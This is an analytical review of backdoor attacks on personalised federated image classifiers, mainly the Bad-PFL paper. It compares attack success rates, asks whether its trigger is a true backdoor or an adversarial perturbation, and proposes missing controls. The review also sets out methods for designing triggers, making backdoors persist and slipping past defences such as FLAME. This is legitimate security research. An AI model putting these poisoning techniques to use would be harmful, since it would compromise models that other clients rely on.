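The main experiment compares Bad-PFL with six patch attacks on CIFAR-10: model replacement, Neurotoxin, PGD-Bkd, DBA, FCBA and LF-Attack, which poisons mainly the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The training methods include SCAFFOLD, which corrects clients' updates for drift towards their own data, and FedPAC, in which clients share the feature extractor and each client builds its classifier from a weighted mix of several clients' classifiers.

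| Method | ASR of the six patch attacks | Best patch attack | ASR of Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.8% to 97.3% | FCBA | 99.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 54.4% to 99.9% | FCBA | 99.8% |
| FedProx | 37.6% to 88.9% | FCBA | 99.7% |
| Ditto | 69.0% to 79.2% | FCBA | 94.1% |
| FedBN | 27.5% to 59.5% | Neurotoxin | 82.2% |
| FedRep | 12.8% to 28.4% | Neurotoxin | 98.0% |
| FedPAC | 15.8% to 82.1% | Neurotoxin | 99.1% |

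Under plain FedAvg, Bad-PFL leads the best patch attack by less than three points. The lead is larger with personalisation and reaches nearly 70 points under FedRep, the largest gap. This pattern would follow if private classifiers do not respond to patches but must respond to features of the target class.

Patches failed under partial model-sharing, except for Neurotoxin's, which reached 82.1% under FedPAC. An honest FedPAC client's classifier may include part of a compromised client's classifier, which could carry over the link between the patch and the target class. But the same could have happened with DBA, FCBA and LF-Attack, which stayed below 20%, so this can't be the full explanation. Neurotoxin's results under FedPAC were lower on the other two datasets, at 46.9% on CIFAR-100 and 57.1% on the house numbers of SVHN.

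Results on those datasets were otherwise similar. Under the five methods from FedProx to FedPAC in the table, Bad-PFL's ASR was between 94.0% and 99.2% on CIFAR-100 and between 96.9% and 99.5% on SVHN. The best patch attack's ASR ranged from 24.0% under FedRep to 65.2% under Ditto on CIFAR-100, and from 25.2% to 85.2% on SVHN. Under SCAFFOLD, FCBA and Bad-PFL were both close to 100% on all three datasets, with FCBA slightly higher.

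The attack also works on other networks. Under FedRep on CIFAR-10, its ASR was between 84.2% and 99.3% on five convolutional networks and 98.9% on a vision transformer. An attacker can also target every class by using a separate generator for each, which lowered the ASR by less than two percentage points under both FedBN and FedRep.

The comparison doesn't prove that Bad-PFL succeeds because of natural features, because the six patch attacks use fixed patterns, while Bad-PFL computes its trigger from the model. PFedBA also computes its trigger, and it did about as well with an artificial patch under FedRep in its own experiments. Fan and colleagues tested PFedBA only with defences in place, so there is no direct comparison of the two attacks without them. The FedBN row is also uncertain, because a plain patch beat Bad-PFL on CIFAR-10 in the *DCInject* experiments.

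### What each part of the trigger contributes

Fan and colleagues varied the limit on one component while keeping the other at 4/255. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Limit on the component that varies | Target component, FedBN | Target component, FedRep | Noise, FedBN | Noise, FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (component absent) | 13.7% | 12.8% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 54.9% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
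| 2/255 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 88.9% |
| 3/255 | 80.0% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 93.9% |
| 4/255 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

Without the target component, the attack's ASR is barely higher than the roughly 10% scored by a model with no backdoor. The noise stops the model from classifying an image of a car correctly, but the model can then assign it to any of the nine other classes and seldom picks the target class. Without the noise, the target component still has an ASR of 69% under FedBN and 79% under FedRep, well above any of the patch attacks under FedRep.

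Clean accuracy differs slightly from row to row, which suggests that Fan and colleagues repeated the whole federated training for each setting. If so, the compromised clients in the first row trained their models to classify noisy images as the target class, and this had almost no effect on the personalised models. Noise that depends on each image and its true class may vary too much between images for a model to learn a common pattern. The attack seems to work only if the noise pushes images towards the target class.

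When the target component is weak, its strength matters more under FedBN than under FedRep. A change of one step gives an attack success rate of 23% under FedBN and 55% under FedRep, while a change of two steps gives about 79% under both.

### Does the perturbation contain features of the target class?

Fan and colleagues claim that the trigger contains the features a network uses to recognise the target class, whether or not people can see them. "Natural" therefore cannot mean recognisable to a person. Their example images look the same with and without the trigger, and amplifying the perturbation 20 times shows a pattern that differs from image to image. They support their claim with plots of the network's features and a retraining test.

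A t-SNE plot shows the global model's last-layer outputs for every CIFAR-10 test image and for the target components that the generator produced from those images. With "airplane" as the target class, the target components largely overlapped with the real aeroplanes.

This shows that the global model responds to the pattern as it does to aeroplanes, but the generator was trained on the same model to produce nearly that result. The overlap would look similar if the poisoned training had taught the model to treat an arbitrary pattern as an aeroplane. The plot also uses patterns that Fan and colleagues amplified to the overall strength of a normal image. If an image's colour values have a root mean square of half the full range, the patterns were amplified at least 32 times. A network can respond differently to a strong pattern on its own than to a faint one on top of a car.

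In a second set of plots, clean test images formed neat clusters by class, while noisy images of cars, dogs, horses and trucks were scattered away from their class clusters. This fits the noise's purpose, although, again, the noise comes from a gradient chosen to produce that outcome.

For the retraining test, Fan and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 instead of using the attacked model. They altered only the target class's training images and measured accuracy on clean test images. The target components came from the generator they had trained in the FedRep experiment. The last column can be calculated from the other two because each class has the same number of test images.

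| Change to the target class's training images | Accuracy on the target class | Accuracy on all classes | Average accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Noise | 6.7% | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| Noise and target component | 39.1% | 72.9% | 76.7% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the noise destroyed the features of the target class, so the network could not learn them, and that the target component restored some of them. The target component helped a new network, which suggests that the component is meaningful outside the attacked model.

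Both steps have other possible explanations. Only the target class's training images contained noise, so the network could have learned to recognise that class by the noise. It would then misclassify clean test images of that class, even if the class's features were still present in the training images.

The recovery may occur partly because the noise and the target component cancel each other. For an image that already belongs to the target class, the noise pushes away from that class and the target component pushes towards it, so they should often work against each other. Fan and colleagues found that the signs of the two components agreed in only 26% of pixels over 1,000 samples, whereas unrelated patterns would agree in about half. The noise changes a value by four steps and the target component changes it by at most four, so where their signs differ, the total change is smaller than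 with the noise alone. The network in the third row may have done better simply because its training images were closer to the originals.

Training another network with weaker noise and no target component would show how much of the recovery is due to cancellation. Even cancellation would slightly support Fan and colleagues, because a pattern that undoes the removal of aeroplane features must point roughly towards those features.

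Examples in the paper's appendix, however, suggest that the trigger may mix real class features with a pattern that the attacker taught the model. In one example, the combined perturbation mostly altered pixels in the upper right corner of the image, and in others the changes were also concentrated in certain areas. There is no obvious reason for aeroplane features to gather in a corner, but a generator and a model that adapt to each other could settle on a corner pattern that works much like a patch. The retraining test is the better evidence for real features, but it does not show how much of the trigger they make up.

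### Why success varies between clients

An average ASR can hide large differences between clients. On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues measured Bad-PFL's ASR separately on each client's own test set.

| Method | Average | A quarter of clients are at or below | Median | A quarter of clients are at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBN | 82.2% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| FedRep | 98.0% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

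Under FedRep, only two clients had an attack success rate (ASR) below 90%. Under FedBN, about three quarters of the clients had an ASR above the average, so a minority with much lower rates must have pulled the average down. If the average and the distribution come from the same run, the least affected quarter of FedBN clients had an average ASR of about 60% or less, while the typical client had an ASR of about 90%.

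Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because all FedRep clients share the same feature extractor. A perturbation that produces bird features in a compromised client's model therefore also produces them in an honest client's model. The private classifiers offer little protection because they have to link those features to "bird". *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a paper on predicting how long engines will last, also found that private output layers did not protect honest clients when the poison acted on the shared part of the network.

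Under FedBN, clients keep their normalisation layers private, so the same image can produce different features in different clients' models. The generator learns from the compromised clients' models. Suppose the trigger raises a signal from 0.8 to 1.4. A compromised client's layer with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of −1 turns this into 0.4, which passes on to the next layer. An honest client's layer with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 gives $(1.4-0.3)/1.2-1\approx-0.08$, which becomes zero. In the earlier patch example, a signal of 4 passed through the same honest client's layer. Faint perturbations create smaller signals, so small differences between layers are more likely to block them.

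*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) independently supports the idea that differences between models matter. Each of 40 clients computed perturbations on its own model and applied them to the other clients' models, without any poisoned training. On CIFAR-10, the victims correctly classified none of the perturbed images under FedAvg, where all models are identical, 13% under FedEM, a personalised method, and 33% when each client trained alone. The last figure is close to those models' 38% accuracy on clean images, so the perturbations hardly transferred between them.

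Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between clients' decision boundaries on perturbed images. It was 0 under FedAvg, about 4.5 under FedEM and 24 for separate training, and it varied widely between clients under the last two. However, they designed the perturbations to cause any wrong answer, and making another client's model choose one particular class is harder. They did not test FedBN.

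The explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, FedBN resisted Bad-PFL more than FedRep did with all five convolutional networks that Fan and colleagues tried, although the gap shrank from 16 points with ResNet10 to nine with the larger ResNet34. On CIFAR-100, the ASRs were almost equal, at 94.0% under FedBN and 94.8% under FedRep. On SVHN, the ASR was slightly higher under FedBN (99.5%) than under FedRep (97.4%). If private normalisation layers always reduced the overlap between clients' features, FedBN should have had an advantage there too. Perhaps the layers differ less between clients on SVHN, where all images show house numbers, but nobody has measured this.

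### Clients with no images of the target class

The argument for Bad-PFL depends on honest clients having some pictures of the target class. A client with no bird pictures has no examples with $t=1$, so every image contributes $p\,b$ to the gradient for the bird weight $v$. This is positive when bird features are present, so training lowers $v$. For example, an image with $b=0.5$ and $p=0.2$ lowers it from 1 to 0.99 in one step. After many steps, the classifier may hardly ever predict "bird", with or without a trigger.

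The effect should depend on the personalisation method. Under FedRep, a client with no birds in its training data has a private classifier that was never trained to recognise them, so the trigger should often fail. Under FedBN, the same client uses a shared classifier that other clients trained on birds, so it should still be vulnerable. Under Ditto, the effect should lie in between, because the penalty pulls the personalised model back towards a global model that recognises birds.

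Fan and colleagues still expect the attack to work on such clients. They argue that the global model will almost certainly learn the target class from some client, and that the compromised clients strengthen its reliance on the target component. The personalised models then acquire this reliance through their similarity to the global model, and the noise makes the true class harder to recognise. The similarity argument applies to methods with a distance penalty or a shared classifier, but not to FedRep, where each client's classifier is private.

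They also argue that defending a model by fine-tuning it without the target class would make it do badly on that class. This matters for a client that needs to recognise birds. But if a client's data contains no birds, its ordinary fine-tuning already provides this protection, with no loss of accuracy on that data.

The main results provide little evidence either way, because almost every client had some images of every class. The appendix lists class counts for the first ten clients, giving 100 client-class combinations at each level of heterogeneity. At the Dirichlet concentration of 0.5 used in the main experiments, only one combination is empty, because one client has no cat images. The number of empty combinations rises to 22 at a concentration of 0.1 and 29 at 0.05.

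At the main setting, perhaps one client in 100 has no images of a given target class. This would fit with the two FedRep clients whose ASR was below 90%, but Fan and colleagues do not say what data those clients had. They found that Bad-PFL's ASR tends to rise as the data become more IID. More clients then have images of the target class, but their models also become more alike, and either change could help the attacker. Comparing clients with and without the target class at a concentration of 0.1 would separate the two effects.

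## Is a natural-feature trigger a backdoor or an adversarial example?

If a model learns to respond to Bad-PFL's trigger from honest clients' data alone, the trigger should also work on a model that nobody has poisoned. Bad-PFL would then be an adversarial attack, and its poisoning would be unnecessary.

A backdoor trigger works because the attacker altered the model during training, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits the model as it is. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* makes the same distinction between training-time backdoors and test-time "evasion". Patches are easy to classify as backdoors because they have almost no effect on a model that wasn't trained on them. Bad-PFL is harder to classify because the attacker poisons the training and also computes a new perturbation for every image.

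### Why it looks like an adversarial attack

Both parts of the trigger closely resemble methods from research on adversarial examples. The disruptive noise comes from the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step way to compute an adversarial perturbation. The target component lowers the model's loss for a chosen wrong class, as a targeted adversarial attack does. The generator only saves the attacker from solving that optimisation problem separately for each image.

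The size is typical too. Together the two parts can change a colour value by up to 8/255, and Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, use exactly that limit for adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. Most of Bad-PFL's changes are smaller, because the two parts often cancel. The noise moves each value by four steps. If the target component moves it by $a$ steps on average, and the signs agree 26% of the time, as Fan and colleagues measured, the average total change is roughly

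$$0.26\,(4+a) + 0.74\,(4-a) = 4 - 0.48a$$

Since $a$ is at most 4, this lies between two and four steps, which is still enough for an adversarial attack. When Li and colleagues allowed only two steps on ImageNet200, a dataset of photographs, perturbations made on one federated network fooled another in 95.6% of cases.

Fan and colleagues come close to making the objection themselves. They write that Bad-PFL exploits "inherent backdoors" in the global and personalised models, and that any model trained on natural data contains them. Taken literally, that claim includes models from a federation with no attacker.

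### What the poisoning could add

The compromised clients do train the global model on triggered images, though, and the generator and the model adapt to each other over 1,000 rounds. The generator's pattern might affect a clean model too weakly to change its prediction, and the poisoning might strengthen that effect enough to change it.

Suppose a clean model scores a photograph of a car 1.5 higher for "car" than for "bird". The target component can move each of the 3,072 colour values by 4/255 in the direction that favours "bird". If moving one value across its full range would narrow the gap by 0.02 on average, the whole pattern narrows it by $\frac{4}{255}\times 3{,}072\times 0.02 \approx 0.96$, and the model still predicts "car". If poisoned training raises that 0.02 to 0.035, the pattern narrows the gap by about 1.69, and the model predicts "bird".

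In this example the attacker has made the model oversensitive to a feature it already used, rather than teaching it a new one. I would still call any weakness like this a backdoor, because the attack fails without the tampering.

Some of Fan and colleagues' results fit this account. Under FedRep, halving the number of compromised clients among 200 lowered the ASR, and a one-step target component combined with the full noise still worked more than half the time. Neither result is conclusive, because with fewer compromised clients the generator also trains less often and on fewer images, and there is no measurement of how a clean model responds to a one-step pattern. The attack also succeeded with a single compromised client in 100, which is evidence against this account because that client seldom takes part.

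### The missing control

To test how much the poisoning contributes, experimenters could have the compromised clients train the generator as usual but set their poisoning rate $\alpha$ to zero. These clients would then train the global model exactly as honest clients do, and the experimenters would measure the ASR on the other clients' personalised models.

*Bad-PFL* does not report this control in its main text or appendices. Fan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of compromised clients from one to 20, but neither range includes zero. Their no-attack control for FedBN and FedRep covers Neurotoxin and PGD-Bkd but not Bad-PFL's own trigger. They have published their code, so running the missing control should require little more than changing one number.

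Two other tests would help to interpret the result.

| Test | Expected if the poisoning does the work | Expected if the trigger is an ordinary perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Train the generator as usual with a poisoning rate of zero | ASR near 10% | ASR almost as high as with poisoning |
| After an attack that targets "bird", train a new generator for "ship" on the same model | Much lower ASR for "ship" than for "bird" | Similar ASR for both |
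| Apply the trigger from a poisoned federation to models from a separate clean one | ASR near 10% | High ASR, if the models are similar enough |

An advantage of the "ship" test is that both measurements come from the same models. The test would need several target classes, because some classes are easier to imitate than others. Fan and colleagues' experiment with a generator for every class cannot replace it, because the compromised clients in that experiment poisoned the model for all ten classes. Applying the trigger to a separate federation is the least decisive test, since a low ASR could just mean that the two federations had learned different features.

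Controls like these are feasible. *BadDreamer* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that predict traffic scenes for self-driving cars, uses a run with 0% poisoning as its clean baseline and also tests inputs that resemble the trigger. The intended trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, changed the car's planned behaviour in 86.2% of cases, compared with 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle. These differences are good evidence that the model learned something specific from the poisoned data.

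### Attacks by clients that train honestly

The closest substitute for the missing control comes from Li and colleagues, whose malicious clients train honestly and attack only afterwards. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and trained a federated model. They then computed perturbations on a different model, using a ten-step version of the gradient method, and checked whether these also fooled the federated one. To calculate the transfer rate, they took the images that both models classified correctly before perturbation and that then fooled the model used to compute the perturbations. The rate is the share of these images that also fooled the other model.

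| Network | Model used to compute the perturbation | Transfer rate to a federated model | Transfer rate to a centrally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Federated | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| ResNet50 | Centrally trained | 71.9% | 91.5% |
| Small convolutional network | Federated | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Small convolutional network | Centrally trained | 56.6% | 68.2% |

The attacker doesn't need a copy of the federated model. The transfer rate was 70% with a ResNet50 trained only on the data of 5% of the clients, and a stronger attack method raised it to 81%. Bad-PFL's attacker has an advantage over this one, because a compromised client downloads the global model itself.

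These figures make it very likely that Bad-PFL's noise would disrupt unpoisoned models. They are much weaker evidence about the ASR, because Li and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. If a perturbation fooled a model every time but spread the wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes, only 11% would be the target class. Bad-PFL's noise on its own behaves much like this. The control has to establish whether the target component can steer a clean model towards one particular class.

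These experiments also used IID client data and models that were not personalised. Li and colleagues report that more heterogeneous data lower the transfer rate. Kim and colleagues' tests of a personalised method also suggest a lower rate, although many perturbations still transferred.

Fan and Chen, who also co-wrote *Bad-PFL*, turn to adversarial examples in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2026). In their attack, malicious clients use knowledge of their own local models to compute perturbations that fool other clients' personalised models. Accuracy drops significantly under various personalisation methods, and they conclude that personalised federated learning is more vulnerable to such attacks than centralised training. They describe their work as the first systematic study of adversarial threats to personalised systems, although Kim and colleagues had tested one such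 system in 2022.

That conclusion seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that federated models are more robust than centralised ones of similar accuracy, but the two studies assume different attackers. Li and colleagues' attacker has some of the training data but not the model, while Fan and Chen's has a model closely related to the victim's. Bad-PFL's attacker is much closer to Fan and Chen's, which strengthens the suspicion that a good part of Bad-PFL's success would survive without poisoning. Because Fan and Chen report lost accuracy, their results don't show how often a clean personalised model would choose the attacker's class.

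### Why a perturbation can contain real features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial perturbations transfer. As Li and colleagues summarise it, these perturbations are "non-robust features" that the model has learned. Such a feature does help to predict the class, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

Let $y$ be $+1$ for birds and $-1$ for everything else, and let $f(x)$ measure some faint texture in image $x$. The texture is predictive but not robust if

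$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

For example, the texture might measure $+1$ in a typical bird and $-1$ in a typical car, which makes it useful for telling them apart. If a change of 4/255 can shift the measurement by 3, an attacker can move the car from $-1$ to $+2$, which is more bird-like than a typical bird, without a person seeing any difference. The texture is useful to any network trained on similar photographs, so the same change is likely to fool many of them.

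If this explanation is right, the same trigger can both contain natural features and be an adversarial perturbation. In Fan and colleagues' retraining test, the target component helped a new network to recognise the target class. This result supports their claim that the component contains real features, but it cannot show that Bad-PFL is more than an adversarial attack, because a targeted perturbation computed on an unpoisoned model might pass the test too.

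### Backdoors that nobody planted

Researchers who look for backdoors in finished models have run into the same difficulty. Tao and colleagues reported in 2022 that normally trained models can have backdoors too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting tampered models, calls such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. On that usage, whether a weakness counts as a backdoor depends on the model's history as well as its behaviour.

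Inspecting the training data may not show whether an attacker planted the model's response to a feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If a few hundred photographs of birds have the same small mark in the corner, the dataset alone does not prove that the mark is not a real property of birds. People rule this out from what they know about birds and cameras. With Bad-PFL, that knowledge is of limited use, because the feature may well be a real property of birds, and only the strength of the model's response to it would be suspicious.

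A model with a known backdoor poses a similar problem. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes ordinary targeted attacks on backdoored models, aimed at the backdoor's target class, that succeeded at high rates in many configurations. A perturbation that turns "cat" into "dog" might exploit what the poisoned training created or just use the features of dogs, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers addressed this with an attack that guides the image's internal representation towards the region that the original trigger occupies. It is hard to see how to do this for Bad-PFL, which has no original trigger apart from the perturbations its generator finds.

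### What "persistence" would measure

If a patch trigger's ASR stays high after clean training, the model has retained something it learned from the attack. For Bad-PFL, a high ASR could mean only that the retrained model still recognises birds in much the same way as the attacker's copy. In that case, no planted behaviour has survived, and a new model that the attacker never influenced might be just as vulnerable.

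Separating the two requires the ASR on an unpoisoned model, $A_0$. The share of the planted effect that survives is then

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_0}{A_{\text{before}} - A_0}$$

If a hypothetical attack's ASR falls from 95% to 90% after fine-tuning, the share of the planted effect that survives depends on $A_0$, the clean model's ASR. That share is 94% if $A_0$ is 10%, as for a patch, but only half if $A_0$ is 85%, and zero if $A_0$ is 90%. Ideally, $A_0$ would be measured on a clean model after the same fine-tuning, since this might change the clean model's response too.

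The answer also affects which method an attacker would choose. The server can look for poisoned updates, but Li and colleagues' malicious clients do nothing hostile until training is over. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) add that poisoning attacks rely on strong assumptions about how many clients are malicious and how often the server selects them. A careful attacker would therefore not use poisoning if an unpoisoned model is almost as easy to fool.

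### Cleaning the model or making it robust

If the attack succeeds mainly because of the poisoning, the remedy is to keep poisoned updates out of the global model or remove their effects afterwards. If the poisoning contributes little, these measures would leave the main weakness in place, and clients would need models that are harder to fool with small perturbations.

The usual way to get such models is adversarial training, in which clients add perturbed, correctly labelled images to the training data. Xiong and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, arguing that robustness can transfer between clients' models as perturbations do. Fan and Chen instead combine random noise on the inputs with two measures they call input-scaled trace regularisation and parameter sensitivity maximisation.

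Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues' federated ResNet50 correctly classified 92.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.02% of perturbed ones. With adversarial training, the figures were 81.1% and 39.1%, so the model still misclassified most perturbed images. The attacker in that test had full access to the model and needed only to cause any wrong answer. Bad-PFL has to cause one particular answer without seeing the victim's private parameters, so adversarial training might work better against it than the 39.1% suggests.

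Fan and colleagues did not test adversarial training as a defence. The closest method they tested was I-BAU, which also targets oversensitivity to input changes. Adversarial training could help whichever explanation is correct, because it reduces the model's sensitivity to the trigger, whatever the source of that sensitivity. But compromised clients could skip it, and because they also train the shared extractor under FedRep, they could use their updates to restore the sensitivity that honest clients were trying to remove.

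## Which backdoors last when clients keep training on clean data?

Clean training can weaken a backdoor both during and after federated training. Updates from honest clients may overwrite it in rounds without a compromised client, or after the attacker has left. Once federated training ends, clients may train their models further on their own data or apply a method designed to remove backdoors. Researchers call survival in any of these situations persistence, but a backdoor that survives one of them may not survive another.

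### When the server rarely selects the attacker

Fan and colleagues treat their experiment with one compromised client in 100 as a test of persistence, because the server selects that client in only about one round in ten. Bad-PFL still reached an attack success rate of 94.0%, while the rates for Neurotoxin and LF-Attack were low.

Patch attacks did much better on IID data:

| Compromised clients out of 100 | Neurotoxin, FedBN | PGD-Bkd, FedBN | Neurotoxin, FedRep | PGD-Bkd, FedRep |
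|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 84.8% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 92.5% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| 15 | 96.0% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

Fan and colleagues explain that when data are IID, a model that fits the attacker's data also fits everyone else's, so honest training hardly changes it. They write that honest updates erase the backdoor only when data are non-IID. Their own figures suggest that backdoors can also weaken on IID data, since Neurotoxin lost 24 points under FedBN when the number of compromised clients fell from ten to one.

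However, this test doesn't separate how long a backdoor lasts from how much poisoning it needs. Ten compromised clients together send about 1,000 poisoned updates over 1,000 rounds, while one sends about 100. A low ASR could mean that honest clients erased the backdoor between the attacker's appearances, or that the attacker never planted it properly. With a one-in-ten chance of selection each round, a single compromised client's last poisoned update is also only nine rounds old on average when training ends. Bad-PFL's 94.0% is therefore good evidence that the attack needs little poisoning, but weak evidence that its effect lasts.

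### When the attacker leaves

Experimenters can measure forgetting separately by letting the attacker plant the backdoor and then continuing training with honest clients only. Two studies from 2025 did this in ordinary federated learning, where all clients use the global model.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, blame short-lived backdoors on the usual way of planting them. An attacker normally trains the model to connect the trigger directly to the target label. In their view this creates a separate task, with unusual updates that honest ones dilute. SPA instead trains the model to give triggered images the same internal features as real images of the target class. If $\mathcal F$ produces the features, $\delta$ is the trigger and $s$ measures distance, the attacker minimises

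$$\frac{1}{|D_a|\,|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_a}\sum_{x_t\in D_t} s\big(\mathcal F(x\oplus\delta),\,\mathcal F(x_t)\big)$$

Here $D_a$ is the attacker's dataset, $D_t$ is the part of it in the target class, and $\oplus$ adds the trigger. Another term keeps the features of clean images close to those the current global model produces for them.

Their distance compares two groups of feature lists as wholes by projecting both onto random lines, sorting the positions on each line and comparing them in order. If two triggered car images land at 1 and 3 on a line and two bird images at 2 and 5, the method pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 5. In a test of alternatives on CIFAR-10, this distance led to an ASR of 99.9%, against 88.8% for the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

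The attacker also computes the trigger by searching for a pattern that pushes the global model's predictions towards the target class but barely changes the features of images already in that class.

In the persistence test, three compromised clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and honest clients then trained the model until round 3,000. SPA's ASR stayed above 90% for the remaining 900 or so rounds. The other attacks' ASR fell quickly, except for A3FL's, which lasted about as long as SPA's. A3FL optimises its trigger to keep working on a model that is being trained to unlearn it. In another test, SPA's backdoor lasted even though a single attacker took part in only ten consecutive rounds.

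By round 2,000 a model has largely finished learning, so honest clients' updates are small and any backdoor should fade slowly. This makes 900 late rounds a milder test of persistence than 900 early ones, but it can't explain SPA's advantage, because the patch attacks faded under the same conditions.

Some of the backdoor effect that lasted for 900 rounds under SPA may have been there before the attack. SPA's trigger is close to an adversarial perturbation, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as exploiting a vulnerability that the global model already has. In their ablation tests, the two model-training terms without a computed trigger gave an ASR of 68.1%, and adding the computed trigger raised it to 94.4%. Every version included the feature-matching step, so there is no figure for the trigger on an unpoisoned model.

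Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, offer nearly the opposite diagnosis. They argue that backdoors fade because the backdoor task is too closely tied to the main task, so honest updates to one disturb the other. Their attack, EDBA, looks for a trigger $T$ that changes the model's output as much as possible:

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_{(x,y)} d\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

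Here $f$ gives the scores for all classes, and $d$ is large when the two score vectors point in different directions. As in other attacks, the compromised client then trains on triggered images with the target label. It recomputes the trigger as the model changes.

In a test on non-IID CIFAR-10, compromised clients took part for the first 400 rounds and then left. EDBA's ASR stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the ASRs of BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined. The attacks came early, when the model still had much to learn, which made this test harder than SPA's in that respect.

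The comparison with the other attacks is less convincing. The server was running FLAME, a defence that filters updates and adds noise, so the results also reflect how well each attack got past FLAME. BadNets is also a poor benchmark because its ASR was only 9.4% in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, even with no defence. Its backdoor may therefore have been weak before the clean training began.

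### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two general explanations of why backdoors fade conflict. Zhu and colleagues blame the separation between the backdoor and the ordinary task, while Wang and colleagues blame the connection between them. The objectives of EDBA and SPA are easier to reconcile, because EDBA compares an image with its own triggered version, while SPA compares the triggered image with images of the target class.

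Suppose a model scores each image for "bird" and "car", in that order. It gives $(0, 3)$ to a clean car, $(3, 0)$ to a real bird, and $(3, 0.3)$ to the car with the trigger. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. It is 0.10 between the triggered car and the clean car, and 0.995 between the triggered car and the bird. The trigger has moved the car's output far from the original, as EDBA requires, and close to the bird's, as SPA requires.

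The objectives do conflict on images that already belong to the target class. SPA's trigger should leave a bird's features almost unchanged, while EDBA's should change the model's output as much as possible. This hardly matters to an attacker, who has little reason to put the trigger on a bird.

The gradient argument behind PFedBA may explain how both could work. Matching the target class's features may align the backdoor's gradient with the ordinary task's, so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the tasks are separated instead, the two gradients may be at right angles, so that clean training does not change the backdoor. This is only a possible explanation, because neither study reports how these gradients behave during the clean rounds after the attacker leaves.

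Wang and colleagues also say that their perturbations align more with the model's internal features than ordinary adversarial noise does. They base this on pictures of a few triggered images, which are weak evidence about internal features. If they are right, EDBA has more in common with SPA than the name of its goal, "task distinction", suggests.

Neither result covers the hardest step in attacking personalised models. A backdoor that lasts 1,000 rounds in the global model must still work when combined with each client's private parameters. SPA's approach seems better suited to this, because honest clients' classifiers have to recognise the target class's features anyway.

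### Why two studies of fine-tuning disagree

After federated training, a client can continue training on its own clean data. Fan and colleagues tried this with the personalised models from FedBN and FedRep. Fifteen training steps are roughly one pass over a client's data.

| Attack and method | Before | After 15 steps | After 30 steps | After 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FedBN | 59.5% | 40.0% | 32.1% | 18.4% |
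| LF-Attack, FedBN | 44.6% | 32.3% | 25.5% | 18.7% |
| Bad-PFL, FedBN | 82.2% | 81.1% | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Neurotoxin, FedRep | 28.4% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| LF-Attack, FedRep | 12.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Bad-PFL, FedRep | 98.0% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The patch backdoors nearly disappeared under FedBN within three passes over the clean data, and the models' clean accuracy rose by one or two points. Bad-PFL remained almost as effective as before. That fits the claim that clean data support its trigger, but an ordinary adversarial perturbation should last just as well.

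Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored global model for 5, 10, 20 and 50 passes over each client's data, and the Blended trigger's attack success rate stayed the same.

| | Qin and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet10 |
| Attack | Blended picture, by data poisoning | Neurotoxin and LF-Attack |
| Starting model | Global model from FedAvg | Personalised models from FedBN or FedRep |
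| ASR at the start | About 77% | 12.8% to 59.5% |
| Longest fine-tuning | 50 passes | 45 steps, about three passes |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | Not stated for fine-tuning, 0.1 during federated training |

A shortage of clean examples on each client can't be the main reason Qin and colleagues' backdoors lasted, though they suggest it. Fan and colleagues' clients also had about 500 images each, and their patch backdoors faded in three passes. Qin and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning works poorly when only a small share of the training data was poisoned. That share was 0.55% in their experiments, while Fan and colleagues' attackers gave triggered images a weight of 20% on a tenth of the clients, or about 2% overall, so the difference is at least in the right direction.

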